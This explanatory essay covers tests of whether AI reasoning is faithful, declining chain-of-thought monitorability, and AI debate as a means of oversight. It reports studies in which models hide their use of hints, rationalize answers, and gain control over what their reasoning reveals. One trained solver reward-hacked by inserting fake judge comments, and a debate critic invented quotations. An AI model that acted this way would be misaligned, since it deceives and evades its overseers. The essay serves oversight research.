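Basu and Chakraborty's main test removes one sentence of reasoning at a time. They call the share of deletions that change the answer *necessity*. They also show the model each sentence alone, and call the share of sentences that are enough to recover the answer *sufficiency*. Their score for faithfulness is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

so it is high when every step matters and no step is enough alone. These are some of their results:

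| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% |
| Grok-4 with reasoning (xAI) | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |

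Reasoning is called *decorative* when it does not improve accuracy and no single step matters. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a review that reads "very, very slow". All five supported a negative verdict, and deleting any one of them did not change the verdict.

If a model's reasons are redundant, deleting any one of them should leave its answer unchanged, whether or not the reasons produced it. Suppose a diagnosis rests on five findings, any three of which would be enough. Deleting one finding never changes the diagnosis, so each finding has a necessity of zero, even though the diagnosis depends entirely on the list. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning also leaves the question intact, so the model can still find the same fact there.

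One of Basu and Chakraborty's own experiments supports this more innocent reading. They wrote some reviews with a single clue and others with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Necessity rose from 3 per cent on the single-clue reviews to 35 per cent on the conflicting ones for Claude Opus, and from 8 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Steps mattered more when the verdict was a close call, so a low score on easy questions may reflect how easy the questions are more than anything about the model.

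The high scores are also doubtful. A film review has only two possible verdicts, so a model with no grounds for its verdict would still be right about half the time. Yet one sentence of o4-mini's reasoning led it back to its original verdict only 1.6 per cent of the time. Again, the model probably often returned nothing usable, which the test would count as a sign of faithful reasoning. The mathematics scores may have the same fault, but it would be harder to spot because a guess at a mathematics answer is almost never right.

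This also weakens the study's explanation. Basu and Chakraborty credit the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. They also cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points when it rewarded only correct answers.

Asking a model to justify each step does little to make the steps necessary to its answer. When Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 per cent.

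### Planting an error in an easy sum

Another test is to change a step so that it leads to a different answer, and see whether the model follows the changed step. Suppose a model adding 17 and 25 writes that 7 + 5 = 12, carries the 1, and gets 42. An auditor changes the first step to 7 + 5 = 13 and lets the model finish. A model that relies on its written steps will answer 43. If it answers 42, its reasoning counts as unfaithful under this test.

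But 42 is the right answer, and a person who read the altered working would also give it, because the sum is easy to do in one's head. Cox and colleagues make the same point about questions so simple that a model can answer them without writing anything. A user would probably want the model to ignore the planted mistake, even though this means the written steps did not produce the answer.

The model had the answer 42 before it wrote the steps, but that answer still depended on the numbers in the question. If the question had been 17 + 26, the model would have answered 43. Its answer is therefore good evidence of the sum. The written steps add nothing to that evidence, just as the next-door neighbour's report of a van added nothing when she was repeating what she had heard. To find out whether the answer can be trusted, an auditor should change the numbers in the question, because changing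 the steps tests only the explanation.

A model can give a right answer after faulty working even when nobody has planted an error. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports this in grade-school mathematics. A pupil who copies the method will learn something false, though a user who needs only the total may not mind.

Models can also follow planted errors even when they don't need the reasoning. Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning about anachronisms with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, and every model changed its answer more than half of the time. Yet reasoning had raised accuracy on this task by only about one percentage point on average, and deleting it seldom changed the answer. Following a planted error therefore shows that text can override a model's first answer, though the model's own reasoning may not normally do so.

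### Adding a misleading hint

The auditor can also change the question rather than the reasoning, by adding something that should not affect the answer. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples before a multiple-choice question so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice.

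In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into test questions for reasoning models and checked whether the models disclosed using them. According to Cox and colleagues' summary, the models did so less than 20 per cent of the time. The result also depends on which text is checked, because some models write a long private chain of thought and then a shorter explanation for the user. In a study of twelve reasoning models by Yüksel and colleagues, cited in Jeripity Venkata's *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the models acknowledged an influential hint 87.5 per cent of the time in the private text but only 28.6 per cent of the time in the explanation.

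To calculate a disclosure rate, an auditor has to know how many answers the hint changed. Suppose a model chooses option B in 20 runs out of 100 without a hint and in 60 out of 100 with one. About 20 of those 60 answers would have been B anyway, so the hint changed only about 40. If 12 of the 60 mention the hint, the disclosure rate may be as high as 12 / 40, or 30 per cent, whereas dividing by all 60 answers would give 20 per cent.

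The type of hint also matters. A note that a professor favours option B is some evidence for B, so a model may reasonably use it. Its written reasoning should mention the note, but using it doesn't make the answer worse. The order of the options, or which letter was correct in earlier examples, is no evidence about which option is correct.

### Asking the question both ways round

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave better when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), avoided hints by asking pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Unless X and Y are equal, exactly one answer should be yes. Some models systematically tended to say yes to both, or no to both, and wrote reasoning to justify each answer.

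A model that defends "yes" both times must go wrong in at least one of its arguments. It may use different figures for the same thing, change the standard of comparison, or draw a conclusion that does not follow. A reader who sees only one of the two conversations may find nothing wrong. The rates ranged from 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

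A single contradictory pair proves little, because an uncertain model will sometimes contradict itself by chance. Suppose X is bigger and the model answers each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently. It will answer yes to both with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and no to both with the same probability. Almost a third of the pairs will then be contradictory without any bias towards either word. If 28 per cent of pairs are yes-yes and 4 per cent are no-no, the total is the same, but something is pushing the model towards yes. Auditors therefore have to ask each question many times.

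Passing the test doesn't prove good reasoning either. A model may have no good basis for the answer that Y is bigger and still argue for it consistently, however the question is worded.

### Opposite answers with nearly the same reasons

A model's stated reasons are suspicious in a different way if they barely change when its answer does. Jeripity Venkata gave eight models factual questions and a document containing a false answer. In one version, the model answered first, and the user then said they had found a source that disagreed. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

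In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer in one version and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and used a similarity measure to compare the reasoning, with identical texts scoring 1. The average similarity was 0.784 when the answers were opposite, 0.817 when a model gave the same answer both times, and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

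One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki was a Japanese amateur astronomer, had helped to discover a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. In one response it concluded that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and in the other that the document was wrong. Since the same three facts appeared in both responses, they don't explain why the conclusions differed.

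This does not show that the models were rationalizing. The two prompts gave different instructions about how far to trust the document, so the same facts could properly lead to different answers, just as the same testimony may be enough to win a civil case but not a criminal one. The phrases that Jeripity Venkata removed were also the ones most likely to show which source the model had relied on. Measures of this kind also depend heavily on subject matter, so two arguments about an astronomer will score as similar even if they contradict each other.

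GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Its reasoning scored 0.132 lower on similarity when its answers were opposite than when they matched, though this is based on only 12 cases. When the user challenged its earlier answer, it cited specific facts, such as a birthplace in Norway. When told to use its own knowledge, it said it had none. Jeripity Venkata counts this as a link between reasoning and decision. But a model that invents reasons to fit its answers would show the same pattern, so text similarity can't show whether the reasoning or the answer came first.

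### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the answer before the model has written anything. At each point in a text, the model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers. Cox and colleagues recorded these numbers at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. From 500 training questions for each task, they calculated

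w = (average activity before a "yes" answer) − (average activity before a "no" answer).

For each of 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activity pointed in the direction w, and used this to predict the final answer. Their measure of success, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

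| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was easier to predict on tasks where reasoning helped less. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped slightly more on average than on any other task, the prediction scores for the five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. On the other three tasks, all but one score was above 0.9. This suggests that the models often worked out the logic problems while writing, but already had answers to most of the other questions before they started.

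Being able to predict a model's answer is by itself weak evidence that the answer was settled before the model wrote its reasoning. Anyone can predict that a competent adult will say 17 plus 25 is 42, even if that adult needs a pencil to work it out. Likewise, the measurement might detect some feature of the question that usually goes with "yes".

Cox and colleagues therefore tried to change the answer by *steering* the model, which means adding a multiple of w to its activity, or subtracting one, while it was writing. This flipped more answers than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w. The comparison matters because a strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which flips about half of all yes-or-no answers.

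In some of the flipped answers, the model made up a fact. Asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, a steered model wrote that Messi was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call these invented facts confabulation, and they resemble the explanations that people gave for choosing a face they had rejected. In other flipped answers, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Still others had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, and these became more common as the researchers steered the model more strongly.

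Cox and colleagues accept that the steering may have pushed directly on the word "yes" or "no", as well as on an earlier decision, because it continued while the model wrote its final answer. A direct push would explain the cases where true premises led to the wrong conclusion, but not the invention about Messi. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. On the one reasoning model they tried, the researchers had some success predicting the answer but little success changing it. Their experiments show that a model can write reasons to fit an answer that something else has pushed it towards, but not how often this happens without steering.

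### The pattern that does indicate rationalization

An unchanged answer is ambiguous in all these tests. The clearest sign of rationalization is that the answer follows an irrelevant cue and the stated reasons change to fit it.

Suppose a model must choose the better of two essays, one short and one long. It prefers the short essay for being concise when that one comes first, and the long essay for being thorough when the order is reversed. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but only the order has changed, and order cannot affect the quality of the essays. The prejudiced participants in the college admissions study did something similar when they gave the most weight to whichever credential was weaker for a black applicant.

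An auditor can interpret the possible results like this:

| What the auditor changes | The answer | The stated reasons | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that matters | Changes as it should | Change with the fact | The answer depends on the question |
| A step in the working of an easy sum | Stays correct | Contain the planted error | The model did not need the written steps |
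| An irrelevant cue | Stays the same | Stay much the same | This cue had no influence |
| An irrelevant cue | Follows the cue | Mention the cue | A bad influence, openly stated |
| An irrelevant cue | Follows the cue | Change to fit and omit the cue | Rationalization |

The last result also affects how much a user should trust the answer. If the model prefers whichever essay comes first, it is about as likely to prefer the first essay when that essay is worse as when it is better. Its verdict and the reasons it gives therefore have likelihood ratios close to 1, so they provide almost no evidence about which essay is better. In the easy sum, only the written reasons lose their value as evidence.

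One pair of essays is not enough, because a model's choice may change at random. As with reversed questions, the auditor needs to test many pairs and check whether the changes favour one position. A result that shows no bias applies only to the cues the auditor thought to test. A model whose choice doesn't depend on the order of two essays may still favour the one with the more impressive title.

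### How far such audits can be trusted in late 2026

Tests that alter the reasoning are most informative when a model could not have found the answer without writing, which is true of fewer problems than it used to be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve with no written steps. According to a Chinese news report on its results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed at most about 6 minutes' worth. As with the easy sum, the right answer to a 40-minute problem may no longer depend on the written working.

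AISI is mainly interested in *monitorability*, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because written reasoning can leave out much of what produced an answer and still reveal that a model plans to break a rule. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

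OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and easier when they reasoned for longer. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), OpenAI welcomed the finding that models had trouble controlling what their reasoning contained. By December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that models could control their reasoning better when asked to.

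OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) connects these trends with how companies build models. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more without written steps, and some design changes add to this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. If they are right, the problem comes partly from the same improvements that make models more useful, so companies are unlikely to avoid it without deliberate effort.

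Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because a model that writes down a plan to cheat has given strong evidence against itself. Reasoning that looks innocent is the weaker kind of evidence, and it weakens further as models write down less. Suppose that a model cheats on 10 per cent of tasks, that its reasoning reveals 80 per cent of the cheating, and that honest work never looks suspicious. After reading innocent reasoning, an auditor should put the chance of cheating at

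(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 per cent.

If the reasoning reveals only 40 per cent of the cheating, the figure is 6.3 per cent, not much lower than the auditor's initial 10 per cent.

Reading a model's internal activity might make up for some of this loss. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic researchers are putting more effort into such methods because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses some of them to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. AISI likewise says that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning. For now, an auditor who needs to know why a model gave an answer has to combine several tests and should check that they would not all miss the same thing.

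## What a debate adds for someone who must judge the arguments

Jurors, editors and most other people who judge arguments can let an opponent attack one and see whether it holds up. They can't change the question and check whether the answer changes, as an auditor with access to a model can.

The bridge owner's consultant would probably have found her three arguments for allowing heavier lorries even if the bridge were too weak. Suppose the council asks a rival engineer to find fault with her case. If the bridge is too weak, he has a 70 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw and convincing the council of it. If the bridge is strong enough, he has a 10 per cent chance of convincing the council of a flaw that doesn't exist. Her case therefore has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the bridge is strong enough and a 30 per cent chance if it is too weak, so its survival has a likelihood ratio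 of 3 in favour of her conclusion. A successful objection would have a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or 1 to 7.

For this to work, the engineer must be about as skilled as the consultant, see the same measurements and be able to show the council what he finds. The council must also reject most invented flaws:

| The critic | Objection succeeds if the bridge is strong | Objection succeeds if it is weak | Likelihood ratio if the case survives |
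|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skill and the facts, and can show the flaws | 10% | 70% | 3.0 |
| Has less skill or fewer facts than the consultant | 10% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Finds the flaws but cannot make the council see them | 10% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Convinces the council of invented flaws too | 65% | 70% | 1.2 |

### Nine arguments from one person

Without an opponent, listeners have to decide for themselves what a long list of arguments is worth. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo varied the number of arguments (three or nine), their strength, and how much the issue mattered to the reader. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano) describes an experiment of this design, in which students read an editorial supporting a campus policy. Students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Those with more at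 stake were persuaded by nine strong arguments but put off by nine weak ones. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest that less careful readers follow the rule of thumb that long messages are strong.

The careful readers were not necessarily better at finding the truth. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out, Petty and Cacioppo counted a message as strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts in people who had been told to think about it. So their results show that readers with something at stake respond to how convincing the arguments seem, which a skilled advocate can control.

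Catapano and two colleagues later found that a long list of arguments can also make the writer seem biased. In their first experiment, 369 people saw a social media post that gave three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine thought the writer more expert but also more biased. They rated the coffee slightly higher but were no more interested in trying it. In the second experiment, 374 people read one or ten favourable reviews of a restaurant by a single reviewer. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem more expert and more biased, and were no more persuasive than one.

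A third experiment, with 969 people, varied the number of reviews from one to ten. Participants became more suspicious as soon as there was a second review, probably because 84 per cent of them expected a reviewer to post only one. Both reactions are reasonable, since people can produce arguments more easily if they know the subject or if they have already fixed on a conclusion. These participants had no way to find out which explanation was right for the reviews they read, and an opponent might have helped them do so.

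### Two AI systems and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having AI systems argue against each other so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. In an *AI debate*, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and each system is trained to win.

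Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no answer that would change the judge's mind.

Neither side lists all its reasons. Alice cannot drop her argument about the passport and argue instead that Alaska is pleasant in summer, because a debater who changes argument loses. Each side is meant to rely only on its best line of argument, so that the judge can learn from one exchange what would otherwise require surveying every reason on both sides.

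A debate can make a very large claim easy to check. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. A judge could not count them all, but Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

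The method depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They think this claim should be tested in each setting. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two systems arguing for different digits chose which six pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

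### One adviser or two opponents

Later experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser who argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Researchers usually tell the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the judge learns nothing from which answer it supports and has to rely on its arguments and replies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters and advisers could read them, and a program confirmed whether their quotations were genuine. These are the shares of questions that the judges got right:

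| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the language-model judges more accurate when they heard a debate, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which many of the mistakes people made with a single adviser arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote what the adviser left out.

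Debate helps less when the judge can already see the evidence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better on every task with a debate than with a single adviser whose side was chosen at random. Judges also did better with a debate than without help when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. On other tasks, the comparison with unaided judges was mixed.

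A single adviser can be persuasive without being right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people who were unsure of an answer equally well whether the models argued for the truth or against it. Being persuaded therefore gives an unsure person no evidence that the conclusion is true. The models had relatively less success with falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth, but 45 per cent of the answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

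Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison with human judges, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical questions, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. About half started with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after.

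The debate group gained 16 points, but its members began below 50 per cent and would have gained almost 9 of those points by ignoring their beliefs and guessing at random. The final gap of 9 points between the two groups could also be due to chance, since each had roughly a hundred people or fewer. The result still favours debate, but judges in the debate group were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even afterwards.

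Debate did not reliably help language models as judges. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent with debate, but the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could be chance.

### What the critic must know and the judge must do

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why debate helps in some cases and not others. In their version, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees with the solution, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Because the critic is free to agree, its disagreement is itself evidence, unlike that of a debater told to object.

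Adding the critic helped in three of the five model combinations tested. It raised the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so it could add little.

The judges in those two combinations also checked less for themselves. When OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model judged without a critic, it worked through the problem in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and tended instead to summarise what the two sides had said. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and because both faults occurred together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

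On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a second adviser. This used as much computing as debate but still did worse. A second adviser adds arguments for a solution without adding an independent check of it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement.

### A critic who objects to everything

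So far the models had been told to debate but not trained to win. A model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When trained without a critic, the model learned to insert fake comments from the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training it did this almost every time, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

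In the other version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the solver earned less. The solver's accuracy then reached 74.7 per cent, compared with a peak of 72.6 without the critic, and did not fall away afterwards. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

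The lasting accuracy is the more useful result. Where nobody knows the right answers, nobody can tell when to stop training before accuracy declines.

The critic did not become honest, however. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct work. The mere fact that it objected was then little evidence of an error, just as a boy's report of a van is little evidence if he reports one every day. The judge could learn only from what the critic pointed out, which was sometimes a real gap in the solution and sometimes a quibble about the wording of the problem.

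In early trials with no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer answers, which the judge favoured. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made this judge more accurate. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but they had not trained their critics to win. The judges that benefited from those critics usually checked what the critics claimed.

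### A flaw that neither side can find

An honest critic may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, met this problem when people debated physics questions under rules designed for AI. They had found remedies for several other tricks, such as using a vague phrase and deciding later what it meant. With AI debaters, one can save a copy of the debater when it uses the phrase and ask the copy what it meant, since the copy doesn't know where the debate went next. But they had no remedy for arguments whose flaw the critic couldn't locate, which they called *obfuscated arguments*.

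In a version of their mathematical example, a quick test shows that a certain very large number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime. She divides the range of possible smaller factors into ten parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Her opponent knows this but cannot tell which one, and if he guesses, he will probably choose a true claim. She can then divide the part he chose into ten again.

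In real debates the false step may be one of hundreds of plausible ones. Suppose an argument is what Peirce would have called a chain, with 1,000 steps that must all be true, and the judge checks ten at random. If one step is false, the judge will miss it 99 per cent of the time, so passing the check has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. Now suppose the argument is what Peirce would have called a cable, and its conclusion could be wrong only if at least 250 steps were false. If the conclusion were wrong, ten random checks would miss every false step at most about 6 per cent of the time, so passing would have a likelihood ratio of about 18.

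A judge cannot reject every long chain of argument, because honest arguments are often long too. An expert may reach a conclusion through experience and then need hundreds of steps to justify it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments short enough or robust enough to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution in which the opponent no longer has to find the false step. One debater, the *prover*, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability of each. The prover must then choose one and say whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can check.

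In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, while also saying that they cannot all be true. If the prover says that 90 per cent is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 if that claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since she doesn't know which is false either, her expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A dishonest prover cannot profit from a flaw that she has hidden from herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep her gains close to zero with effort comparable to hers. The proof works only if each claim is divided into no more than a few parts, because its bound on the estimator's effort grows about eightfold with each extra part.

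An honest prover can win only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small errors in the estimates. Suppose 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works. At least 20 of those 80 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most

80 × 0.01 / 20 = 0.04.

This limit of 4 per cent holds even if the studies' errors are connected. For a proof with 80 steps, each with the same 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one step is wrong could be as high as 80 per cent. Many separate pieces of evidence therefore have an advantage over a single long derivation in this kind of debate.

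The procedure rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the procedure cannot distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. They corrected their main theorem in a 2026 version because their first definition of stability contained an error. The theorem doesn't show how often important truths have stable arguments, which was Barnes and Christiano's main worry.

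### Discussion that ends in agreement

Several AI models can also discuss a question without a judge by reading one another's answers and trying again. They often end up agreeing, but this can be weaker evidence than the same agreement among separate votes. Suppose three models favour an answer and two oppose it, and the two then change sides because they are outnumbered. They would have done so whether or not the majority was right, so the final vote of five to none is no stronger evidence than the original three to two.

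Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured why models change their answers. Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions:

| What each copy saw before answering again | Copies that changed their answer | Accuracy of single copies on disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority on all questions |
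|---|---|---|---|
| (First answers) | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Nothing new | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| The others' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

Copies changed more than a third of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so attributing every change to discussion would greatly overestimate its influence. To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases where a copy kept its answer after reconsidering alone. In 960 of them (29.3 per cent), the copy switched to another copy's answer when it saw the others' answers without their reasons. Of these switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

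In another 487 cases, a copy changed its answer only when it also saw the others' reasons, which looks more like persuasion. But 146 of these changes corrected a mistake and 166 introduced one. Although the reasons helped individual copies overall, they did not improve the majority's accuracy compared with reconsidering alone, and they required 57 per cent more text.

The number of supporters had a much clearer effect. In a further test, a copy saw four other answers, and the researchers controlled how many of them were right. The copy's accuracy was 14.0 per cent when one of the four was right, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were. Discussion that works like this makes a majority larger without making it much more reliable. Hao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li, which found that the initial majority vote explains much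 of the improvement that others had credited to several rounds of discussion.

Carro and colleagues found something similar when several judges discussed a debate they had all read. People were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, given conflicting beliefs about the subject, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. When the copies did not have to agree, a lone copy with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone copy with the wrong answer adopted the right one 17.7 per cent of the time.

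Discussion helped when the judges were different models. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9 to 48.1. The researchers had also told the judges in the mixed panels to play people of different backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement. To find out whether discussion has helped their own panel, users need a record of each model's answer before it saw the others, because the final agreement doesn't show how many models reached that answer separately.
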